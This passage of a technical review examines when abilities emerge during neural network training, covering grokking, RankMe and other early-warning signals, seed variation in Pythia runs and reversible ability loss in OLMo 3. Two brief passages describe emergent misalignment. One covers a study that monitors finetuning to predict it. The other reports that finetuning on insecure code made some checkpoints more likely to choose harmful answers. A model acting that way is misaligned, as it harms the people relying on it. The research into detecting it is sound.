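| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together. The circuit here carries out the trigonometric method, and it formed over about 8,000 epochs in which the test loss hardly moved.

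During those epochs the network contained both memorised answers and a method for calculating them. The two agreed on training pairs, but on unseen pairs the memorising components added noise to the scores. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, attributes the poor test performance before grokking to this noise. The trigonometric method can achieve the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removes the memorising components, and test performance improves once the noise is weak enough. Consistent with this, when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies, the restricted network began to answer unseen pairs correctly earlier in training than the complete network did.

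The team's networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok at all without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely). Weight decay can't be essential in every case, though, because the best-known run of Power and colleagues grokked without it, after about a million steps.

### Three dates for one ability

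The ability to add modulo 113 can be dated in at least three ways in this run. The internal onset, when restricted loss began to fall, was around epoch 1,400. Test loss began to improve suddenly around epoch 9,400. The behavioural onset, when test accuracy first met a criterion such as 95%, came later. Its exact date depends on the criterion, but accuracy was approaching 100% some time after epoch 10,000.

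Most of the trigonometric method formed between epochs 2,000 and 9,000, but a researcher who tested only checkpoints from those two epochs would reasonably conclude that the network had learned nothing in between. Both checkpoints would answer the training pairs perfectly and do badly on the others. Saving more checkpoints would not have helped without a different measurement. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score would not have helped either, because test loss is continuous and it was also flat. This distinguishes grokking from jumps created by all-or-nothing scoring. Even a complete log of training and test loss would not show the circuit forming, but anyone with the saved checkpoints could still compute restricted loss.

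The internal onset also needs a criterion, and epoch 1,400 is a lenient choice because restricted loss had only begun to fall and the method was still far too weak to answer questions. For a fairer comparison with behaviour, researchers could keep only the five frequencies and find when the network's accuracy reaches the same 95% criterion. That must happen after epoch 1,400, and the remaining gap before the full network's test accuracy reaches 95% would be the time during which memorised answers obscured a working method.

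The timing also varies with the seed. When Nanda and colleagues trained the same network with four other seeds, memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times.

### A measure that needs the finished network

To compute restricted loss at epoch 2,000, the team had to know which frequencies the network would use at the end of training. These differ between seeds. One of the other four networks used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Somebody monitoring a new run would not know which frequencies to keep, so restricted loss, as defined, can show after training when a capability emerged but could not have given a warning.

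Nanda and colleagues mention a way around this in a footnote. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, so one can compute excluded loss for each and take the largest value. They found the resulting curves broadly similar. A researcher could compute this during a new run, but only because earlier analysis had already shown that such networks add using waves.

Even that knowledge may not carry over to a different network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer networks without attention used all the available frequencies for the same task, and that changing the training settings led to different circuits. In a network that uses all 56, deleting any one would probably have little effect. A fall in restricted loss indicates that the method is forming, but Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory to predict when the test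 score will jump.

Grokking shows that a flat score can conceal a great deal of learning, but it is weak evidence that this is common in large language models. When the team gave their networks enough data, training and test loss fell together. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had been unsuccessful.

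### RankMe and the early collapse

A more general measure would not require knowing how the network solves the task. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, the source of the Pythia results on logical deduction, examined several such measures in small models and favoured RankMe. This measure estimates how many independent directions a model uses to represent a set of examples.

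To compute it, one runs 200 examples of a task through the model and collects the numbers that the final layer produces. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the separate directions in which these numbers vary and the size of the variation along each. Dividing each size by the total gives shares p that add up to one, and then

RankMe = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If four directions have equal shares, RankMe is exactly 4. If one has 70% and three have 10% each, it is about 2.6. The calculation doesn't require the correct answers, and it took about a second per checkpoint for the smallest model.

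The study covered six transformers with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters. Each trained on eight tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. Each run had between 117 and 256 checkpoints, spaced 100 steps apart for the first 10,000 steps. A task counted as acquired once the model's accuracy was at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row, which is a sustained onset with a short waiting period.

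On every task and at every size, RankMe fell sharply between steps 200 and 1,000 and then recovered. The study counted this as a precursor if the lowest point came before the model acquired the task. For the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) at middle difficulty, the lowest point came first at all six sizes, and in all 54 runs when training was repeated with three seeds. The five easy tasks were copying, reversing, comparing, sorting, and deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. The models usually acquired these within 2,500 steps, often while RankMe was still falling, so there was no consistent gap to detect. In a separate table, the rate for hard tasks is 89% in the models with 25 and 85 million parameters. That figure apparently includes the easiest level of each hard task, and the larger of these models could multiply single digits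 by step 500.

The perfect record at middle difficulty is weaker evidence than it seems, because RankMe fell at about the same time whether the model acquired the task soon afterwards, much later or not at all. Four of the models learned to multiply two-digit numbers only between steps 43,000 and 56,000. The smallest model had the same early collapse on multiplication but had not learned that level when training ended at step 100,000. None of the models acquired a hard task at middle difficulty before step 2,600, so reaching step 1,000 would have been an equally reliable precursor. The paper reports part of this problem. Low points in RankMe helped to separate hard tasks from easy ones, but within each group they predicted the order of acquisition no better than chance.

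The paper also checked whether checkpoint spacing affected the result. It had RankMe values for 206 checkpoints of the two smallest models, 76 of the next, 126 of the two after that and 117 of the largest. Wider spacing could move the apparent low point by a few hundred steps, but the precursor rate stayed at 100%. Such a shift could not have reversed the order, because at least 1,600 steps separated the collapse from the first hard task at middle difficulty. The check supports the finding that RankMe fell first, but it does not show that sparse checkpoints are enough to measure a short lead. A stricter check would thin out the checkpoints of a single run, since here the spacing varied with model size.

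The choice of metric made more difference. When the paper dated acquisition to the point where the log-probability of the correct answer was halfway between its first and last values, RankMe reached its low point before acquisition in all the hard cases for the smallest model, but in only 22% of them for the model with 85 million parameters. The paper rejects this definition because accuracy at that point was still 15% or lower. That is reasonable if the question is when the model could do the task. But the 22% result means that the larger models' outputs were often already improving before RankMe reached its low point, so a continuous score would have given an earlier sign.

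The paper also reports evidence of hidden learning from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. Just before the smallest model acquired two-digit addition, it got 43% of answers right, while a probe identified 75% of the individual digits. Much of this gap may arise because the model was scored on whole answers and the probe on single digits. If each digit were right independently 75% of the time, 42% of three-digit answers and 56% of two-digit answers would be correct. Copying gives better evidence, because the model copied no five-digit strings correctly at a checkpoint where the probe identified 81% of the digits. By the same calculation, that rate would give about 35% perfect copies. Even there, the paper notes that the probe itself may have learned part of the task.

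### Warning signals and false alarms

Several other studies have looked for general signs that a network is about to grok. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how far apart a network places examples with different answers, relative to the spread among examples with the same answer. It treats a rise to 2.5 times the ratio's value at step 3,000 as a warning. In eight runs on modular multiplication that differed only in their seed, the warning came 950 steps before grokking on average, with a standard deviation of 250. The total size of the weights, another common candidate, changed about 450 steps after grokking. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, it changed 12,600 steps before grokking, so whether a signal leads or lags can depend on the task. Golwala's measure also needs the correct answers to unseen examples, which makes it less useful for abilities that nobody has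 thought to test.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracked a measure related to RankMe across ten seeds and three arithmetic tasks. The measure always fell below a certain threshold before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Preventing this fall delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, or by about 8,300 when the size of the weights was also held at its normal level. These interventions are better evidence of causation than the order of events alone.

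Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured something that needs only the training data. The method applies two batches of examples in one order and then in the other, and compares the resulting weights. If the order matters much more than it did early in training, the warning goes off. It came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested brackets. On a task that turns written commands into sequences of actions, it came first in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and the other had no detectable warning with a positive lead. For the second task, Xu fitted the formula

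lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

For a run that groks at step 10,000, this formula gives a lead of about 7,800 steps. It cannot hold for runs that grok after about step 39,000, because the predicted lead would be longer than the run up to that point, and Xu's slowest run took about 115,000 steps to grok. The formula also needs the grokking step as an input, so it is better suited to describing past leads than to predicting new ones.

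A signal that appears before test accuracy rises in every successful run may still be useless if it also appears in runs that fail. *Less is More* (2025) compared successful and failed runs on modular addition. Its measure of the local dimension of a network's representations, computed from training examples alone, dropped markedly in the runs that grokked but not in those that didn't. But this result comes from one task, and many studies include few or no failed runs.

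*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* set out to measure false alarms. It first scored various signals on 466 grokking runs, and one that required no labelled data seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test with criteria fixed in advance, that signal also went off in runs that had learned the wrong structure, and it turned out to have been responding largely to experimental changes in the training method. In another group of runs, no signal could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that could not generalise showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before they succeeded. The paper did not test RankMe, but its results are a good reason to doubt any precursor checked only on runs where the ability eventually appeared.

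The paper had more success with copying, using 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed and learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was a previous-token head, the first of the two heads that copying requires, which formed a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned (a rank correlation of 0.977). The step at which training loss crossed a threshold chosen with hindsight predicted the order equally well, but it came only 50 steps before the change. A high correlation therefore does not show that a signal comes early enough to be useful.

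To measure false alarms, the paper trained ten more models on text with no repetition, which gave them no reason to learn copying. None of them set off the warning. It then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. All ten set off the warning. When the warning required both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same time, it no longer gave these false alarms, and it still gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the models that did learn to copy.

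This combined signal partly avoids the problem with restricted loss. It depends on knowing how copying works, but researchers learned that from other networks and can apply it to a new run from the first step. They would have to work out the mechanism once for each capability instead of once for each network. However, the paper points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also have no deliberately blocked runs in which to count false alarms.

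Results from a less artificial setting are modest so far. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tried to predict emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more generally. The paper set a threshold of a 6% rate of such behaviour and compared the first predicted crossing with the first observed one. The predicted crossing came earlier in 4 runs, at the same step in 16 and later in 4. The method predicted a crossing at five checkpoints where the rate was still below 6%, all in runs that later crossed the threshold. It recognised the change well, but gave no advance notice in most runs.

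## Ten random seeds of Pythia and the variation between runs

Networks that differ only in their seed can grok at different times, so the timing in one run may not predict the timing in another well. Checking this in language models takes a lot of compute because each extra seed requires another full pretraining run. The Pythia family and its multi-seed extension, PolyPythias, are the most useful public models for this.

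### Fifty runs with 154 checkpoints each

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) wanted to let outsiders study training itself, not just finished models. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and then trained all eight again on a version without near-duplicate documents. They saved each model at step 0, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, which gives 154 checkpoints per model. No other model family in their comparison offered more than 30 checkpoints for every one of its models.

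Every step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The distance between two late checkpoints is therefore

1,000 × 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152,000 tokens

or about 2.1 billion, out of 300 billion for the whole run. This spacing is much coarser early in training than late. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 a model doubles the amount of text it has seen, but between steps 100,000 and 101,000 it adds only 1%.

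All the models trained on the same version of the text received it in the same order. This makes the sizes easy to compare, but if several sizes change at the same step, the text at that point could be the reason. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more became more accurate on questions whose key terms were common in the training data, a link absent from earlier checkpoints. Because these runs used one seed per size and a shared data order, they can't show whether the same change would happen at step 65,000 in another run.

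van der Wal and colleagues removed this limitation for smaller models. PolyPythias adds nine runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Together with the original runs, that gives ten seeds per size, or 50 runs and 7,700 checkpoints. The training software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so two seeds draw on the same documents but never see quite the same sequences. There are also variants that change only the weights or only the data.

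### One prompt per task

Baherwani and colleagues used the ten seeds at all five sizes to study when four abilities appear. They tested each ability with a single prompt, which a model passes if its most likely next token is correct.

| Task | What the model must do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string of numbers | Some smaller models never pass, but all ten seeds do at 160 and 410 million parameters |
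| In-context repetition | Complete a word that appeared earlier in the prompt | Appears early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next entry in a numbered list | Larger models learn it sooner |
| Indirect object identification | Choose which of two named people receives something | Most seeds often lack it even at about 124 million parameters |

Larger models acquired the abilities more often, and earlier on average. Models of the same size but with different seeds acquired them at different points in training. The paper plots these onset times but doesn't quantify their spread, so the variation is hard to compare with that found in other studies.

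Ten successes out of ten also don't rule out a substantial failure rate. If only three quarters of all seeds led to success, all ten runs would still succeed about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

The bigger weakness is the single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues used only one because different prompts for the same task gave different onsets, which made trends across model sizes harder to measure. The choice was practical, but it means they measured when models became able to solve one particular item. In a check on the 410-million-parameter models, they compared several copying prompts and included only the seeds that could solve all of them. Seven of the ten qualified. All ten had solved the original prompt, so the other three apparently failed at least one of the new ones.

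Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from the prompt. One run may do better than another on a certain string of numbers, even if both learn to copy at about the same time. Averaging the onset over many prompts within each run would show how much variation between seeds remains.

### Finding the onset in eight tests

Testing every checkpoint of all 50 runs would take 7,700 tests for each prompt. Baherwani and colleagues avoided most of these tests by using binary search. Testing every checkpoint is feasible for very small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models handle words with several meanings, tested all 154 checkpoints of nine 14-million-parameter runs, or 1,386 checkpoints in total.

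They first test the final checkpoint, and search for an onset only if it passes. Each test in the search halves the remaining checkpoints, so finding the onset among 154 checkpoints takes at most eight tests. Including the test of the final checkpoint, the 50 runs need at most 450 tests per prompt.

The method works only if a model that has gained an ability keeps it. Suppose a model can solve a prompt from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then loses the ability and regains it for good at step 90,000. The middle checkpoint, step 66,000, fails, so the search moves to later checkpoints and settles on step 90,000 without testing anything near the first success. If the early success instead lasts from step 60,000 to step 70,000, step 66,000 passes, and the search moves to earlier checkpoints and settles on step 60,000. The search finds the sustained onset in the first case and the first onset in the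 second, and one can't tell from the results which onset it found.

Baherwani and colleagues saw no such reversals, but other tests of the same model family give reason for caution. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that, on a task in which a name occurs twice, 160-million-parameter models temporarily do worse than chance, with average accuracy of 27.7% at the lowest point. The dip occurred in all nine runs tested. Three runs changed the seed, three changed only the data order, and three changed only the initial weights. A model that starts near chance, gets worse and then recovers could easily pass a single prompt, fail it and pass it again. In the PolyPythias benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues also saw accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest. Some abilities of OLMo 3 also disappear between neighbouring checkpoints.

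Even when an ability appears and disappears, the search still ends with a failing checkpoint next to a passing one, which is all the next part of the study requires.

### Moving attention patterns back one checkpoint

Between a failing checkpoint and the next one, a model usually takes 1,000 steps, and each step can change all its weights. To find out which changes mattered, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the passing checkpoint into the failing one, a technique called patching. They worked as follows:

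1. They gave the prompt to the later model and recorded each head's attention pattern, S′.
2. They gave the same prompt to the earlier model, but replaced the pattern S in one head with S′. They left the head's values, V, alone, so it produced S′V instead of SV.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated the test for every head.
4. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effects and patched them together.

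They ignored heads that were becoming attention sinks, which they identified by a rise in every token's attention to the first token. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads, so 16 heads are about 4% of the total.

Patching these heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads had a larger effect. In the copying task, one of the most important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that the model needed to copy. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article that accompanies the paper, reports that in one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct token had risen from almost zero to about 0.6, and that patching these two heads alone recovered most of this improvement. In the task with two names, a head that had given much of its weight to "John" moved most of it to the correct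 answer, "Mary".

The earlier model could therefore already produce the right answer once its heads attended to the right tokens. This is good evidence that attention was limiting the model on these prompts. The result is less striking, partly because the team chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt it then tested them on, so some improvement was to be expected, and partly because an attention pattern that points to the correct token supplies much of the solution in a copying task.

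The heads also varied with the prompt. Within a single run, the top 16 heads for one copying prompt were compared with the top 16 for another. On average, the two sets shared 23% of all the heads in either set, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one of the seven runs the overlap was only 7%, barely above chance for that run. Prompts that look like the same task to a person may depend on partly different heads, which could explain why their onsets differ.

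Patching also does not show how fast the attention patterns changed, because the two checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. In a separate experiment, the team trained new 160-million-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, but stopped after 5,000 steps, before any had learned to copy. In-context repetition did appear, and tended to appear earlier in models that had first trained on artificial data, such as sequences of nested brackets. The starting point of a run can therefore also change when an ability appears, although the team warns that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions.

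### When runs split into two groups

Some of the smaller Pythia models had not learned to copy by the end of training. Someone who had trained only one model of each size might mistakenly conclude that copying requires a certain number of parameters. Zhao and colleagues examined this kind of mistake using far more seeds than PolyPythias includes.

For one task, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For another, they trained 250 models at each size to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. In both experiments, the runs at many sizes split into a successful group and a failed one.

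As the addition networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. Most other statistics changed gradually, including the mean score, the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the mean among those runs. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that every run ends with a score of either 0% or 90%, and that larger models are more likely to succeed:

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
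|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A laboratory that trained one model at each size would have a 53% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, which could come at any size from the second to the fifth. In another 45% of cases, the score would go up and down as the models grew. In none of these cases could the laboratory tell from its curve that the chance of success had risen steadily.

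Zhao and colleagues found one real threshold. No addition model succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer. As soon as models passed these limits, a distinct group of successful runs appeared. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated how large a model had to be to succeed.

The two groups remained when the team scored addition by the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which has no pass mark.

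In the experiment with partly scrambled versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the split appeared when multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data. At 5%, most versions scored close to zero, and above 20%, all of them scored roughly at chance or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already reached that level consistently at 10%.

In a third experiment, the two groups learned different systematic rules, and the seed determined which rule a model learned. The team trained 80 models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "does", the verb of the main clause. A model could also learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which here would be "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules equally well, so only the models' test answers showed which rule they had learned. Models with three layers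 mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models were individually more consistent but disagreed more with one another.

These experiments compare models at the end of training, so they can't show whether a failed run would have succeeded later. If onsets vary widely and training stops at a fixed step, late runs count as failures. Part of the difference in success between Pythia seeds may therefore be a difference in timing. This is less likely for Zhao and colleagues, who trained their small models until the models had mastered the training data, but it's still possible because grokking networks begin to generalise long after that point.

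### The same sudden changes in five runs

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found much more agreement between seeds. They trained five models with 124 million parameters, each with different initial weights and a different shuffle of the text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 steps apart by the end, and measured the loss on the same million tokens at every checkpoint.

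The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and many of these changes came at similar points in all five runs. To measure the similarity, the team fitted a smooth curve to the loss on each token, then compared each token's curve in one run with all the curves in another. Typically, the curve for the same token was a closer match than the curves for 99.93% of other tokens.

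This figure may overstate how consistent the timing is. A very common word will end with a low loss in every run and an obscure name with a high one, so two curves for the same token can be close even if their jumps happen at different steps. Chang and colleagues also compared specific properties of the curves, including the final loss, the step at which the model learned the token, and how much it later forgot. The correlations between runs ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, which indicates substantial agreement but leaves room for differences in timing.

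Forgetting was often repeatable across runs. The team looked at 269 tokens that the models predicted very well by the end of training but had forgotten badly at some point. For 92% of these, the loss had risen suddenly by more than 2.5 bits before recovering, which means the probability of the correct token fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value. Binary search would be unreliable for such tokens in any of the runs.

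Chang and colleagues argue from the shared jumps that some abilities depend on earlier ones. Each run trained on the text in a different order, so a particular passage can't have caused the same jump in all of them, and the mixture of text didn't change during training. The models must therefore, they reason, have reached a state that made the new learning possible. The argument is persuasive, although the learning rate also followed the same schedule in every run and may have influenced when some of the changes happened.

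Sudden changes may be consistent here and random in the Pythia experiments partly because the tests differ in difficulty. Chang and colleagues sampled ordinary text in sequences of only 128 tokens, where a few preceding words often suggest what comes next. They found that variation between runs was lowest for common tokens and for tokens that were likely given the previous four, and slightly higher with longer contexts. In the Pythia experiments, copying a long string of numbers depends on finding one distant token, and local word frequencies help little. Chang and colleagues also fitted their curves on a logarithmic scale, where steps 100,000 and 120,000 are close together, but a difference of 20,000 steps is large on a plot of Pythia onsets.

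### What one run can establish

The early stages of training are similar across seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all of them, and a single curve fitted to every model explained 95% of the variation. The heads' location in the network was less consistent. Trott tested 16 checkpoints per run, 12 of them at or before step 1,000, so the study could have missed smaller differences in timing. Larger models seemed to develop the heads earlier and more strongly, but Trott tracked only the strongest head in each model, and a network with 384 heads has more chances to produce a strong one than a network with 48.

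Aoyama and colleagues made finer measurements of when induction heads form. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was between about 2% and 16% of the onset step, depending on the batch and context size. In one setting, the heads formed at around step 970, give or take about 50 steps.

However, models can follow the same timetable and still learn different things. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five seeds at each PolyPythias size. Between steps 16 and 256, the models became much more alike because they were all learning how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, their predictions diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though every model was improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest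 ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and grammatical words, but disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than before it began.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size usually had similar accuracy but often gave different answers to individual questions, so average scores can hide disagreement between seeds. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test, if both models choose each option equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The measured onset of a capability is therefore likely to vary less between seeds when it is based on average accuracy than when it is based on a single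 question.

There is little evidence on whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most and least to learning at each stage. When only the initial weights differed, these kinds of text changed at similar points in every run. Changing the data order may have made slightly more difference.

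One closely recorded run can show that a model of that size can acquire an ability, how quickly it did so, and what changed beforehand. If researchers also patch or disable components, they can learn what the ability depended on in that run. But recording that run more often doesn't let them estimate how likely another seed is to acquire the ability, or when it would.

The value of saving checkpoints more often depends on how these two kinds of uncertainty compare. Suppose the onset of copying varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10,000 steps. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart add an error with a standard deviation of about 290 steps, which raises the total standard deviation only from 10,000 to 10,004. Training another seed would then reveal far more about the typical onset than saving more checkpoints. Denser checkpoints would be more useful in the setting where the onset of induction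 heads varied by about 50 steps, because checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would hide nearly all the variation between seeds.

With only one run, researchers may also fail to notice that it is abnormal. Among the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states, and found that these two runs had left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. They could recognise this because they had eight normal runs to compare against. Even with that comparison, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably how well a run would finish.

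## OLMo 3 and abilities that vanish between neighbouring checkpoints

Binary search for the checkpoint where an ability first appears works only if the model keeps that ability afterwards. OLMo 3 repeatedly loses and regains abilities, even after trillions of tokens of training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter version on simple sums, preceded by worked examples whose answers followed a misleading pattern. It got 81% right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They call these sudden, reversible changes "mode-hopping" because the model seems to switch between copying a shallow pattern and working out the answer.

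### Six tests with a tempting wrong answer

The team tested two sizes of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of Apertus (8 and 70 billion). These models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the usual rule for using a fixed amount of compute recommends, so too little training is unlikely to explain their behaviour. All the checkpoints came from the main stage of pretraining, in which the text is randomly shuffled, so a planned change in the data can't be the cause.

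Each of the six prompt tests sets a tempting answer against the one that the team counts as correct.

| Test | Source of the temptation | Example question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | The examples label good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive" | Label "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive answers | Every example has the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a. What is a? | 83 | 16 |
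| Successive answers | The examples' answers count upwards | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Truthy answers | In the examples, whatever sounds true is true | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | No | Yes |
| Intuitive answers | The wording invites a quick guess | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona questions | The prompt gives 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | None defined | The figure's real doctor |

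The sums in the central example belong to the "successive answers" test. The prompt begins with 32 correctly solved sums whose answers count up from 1 to 32, starting with 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. It then asks for 68 − 62. A model that continues the count will favour 33, and a model that subtracts will favour 6. The team marks the question as correct if the model gives 6 a higher probability than 33.

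The team averaged the results on 494 such questions over four random selections of worked examples. A model that picked between the two answers at random would score about 50%, so a score of 0% means the model favoured the count on essentially every question, whichever examples it was given.

The model's accuracy on ordinary maths word problems stayed stable throughout pretraining, so this doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to subtract. At 2.19 trillion tokens, it lost its tendency to use arithmetic when a pattern suggested a different answer. For some purposes this matters as much as losing the skill, but the two changes need to be dated separately.

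### Where the reversals appear

At OLMo 3 32B's batch size, 20 billion tokens take about 2,400 steps. The dip occurred between two good checkpoints 40 billion tokens apart, or less than eight hours of training.

The smaller OLMo 3 often looked steadier, but only because it kept giving the tempting answer. When it had to count letters after a series of examples with identical answers, its accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model got such questions right more often and also lost the ability more often. On the bat-and-ball problem, the smaller model mostly gave the intuitive answer throughout, while the larger one began to alternate between the intuitive and correct answers after much training. Reversals are easiest to see when a model can produce both answers, so a test that is too hard or too easy for it would show none.

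From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo 3 32B could name Adolf Hitler from the biographical clues in the persona questions about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as where he was born, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The team sampled 200 answers to each question but asked only five questions per person, so a change in how the model handled three or four of them could account for the whole swing.

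The team also fine-tuned many checkpoints, training each a little further on a narrow task. In one experiment, the models were trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function and then had to describe what the function did. In another, they were trained on the distances from an unnamed city to other places and had to identify the city. In the third, they were trained on insecure code, a known trigger of emergent misalignment. In all three, results rose and fell from checkpoint to checkpoint. After training on insecure code, some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely, so an experiment on a single checkpoint could have produced either result.

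### Ordinary noise between checkpoints

Scores on any test vary somewhat between checkpoints, so the dips could be extreme examples of this. To check, Wen and colleagues used the same method of comparing probabilities to test the same models on ten common datasets, including sentiment classification, maths problems and general knowledge, and found that those scores were stable.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. It tracked seven models with up to 13 billion parameters, with checkpoints of the largest about 4.2 billion tokens apart. Scores went up and down throughout training in every task category except translation, eight of the nine, and larger models were not reliably steadier. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong long after early training.

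The two findings are compatible given the size of the changes. Over the last fifth of training, the standard deviation of the 13-billion-parameter model's score was 2.9 percentage points on multiple-choice questions but only 0.6 overall. Individual answers changed a lot, but at different times, so the changes largely cancelled out. If 494 questions switched independently, the average would have a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so a fall from 81% to 0% requires nearly all of them to switch together.

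Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, give a standard way to measure this variation. They take a model's scores at its last n checkpoints and divide their standard deviation by their mean:

noise = standard deviation of the scores ÷ mean score

For the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B, the predecessor of the model that Wen and colleagues tested, noise was 0.012 on MMLU and 0.024 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a score of 75%, a noise of 0.012 is a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The noisiest benchmark at this size, a harder variant of GSM8K, reached 0.100. The same formula gives 0.87 for the three OLMo 3 scores of 81%, 0% and 81.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those three checkpoints were picked to illustrate a dramatic fall and the learning rate is usually low in the last part of a run, which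 makes changes smaller. Even so, ordinary benchmark noise is a poor explanation for a difference this large.

Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with about a billion parameters, changing the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for). A run with many saved checkpoints can therefore give a rough idea of which benchmarks are likely to depend on the seed, but not of what a model trained with another seed would score. In a check on a 7-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints gave an adequate estimate of the noise between checkpoints on 34 of 39 benchmarks, while five usually gave a poor one.

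### The metric and the optimiser

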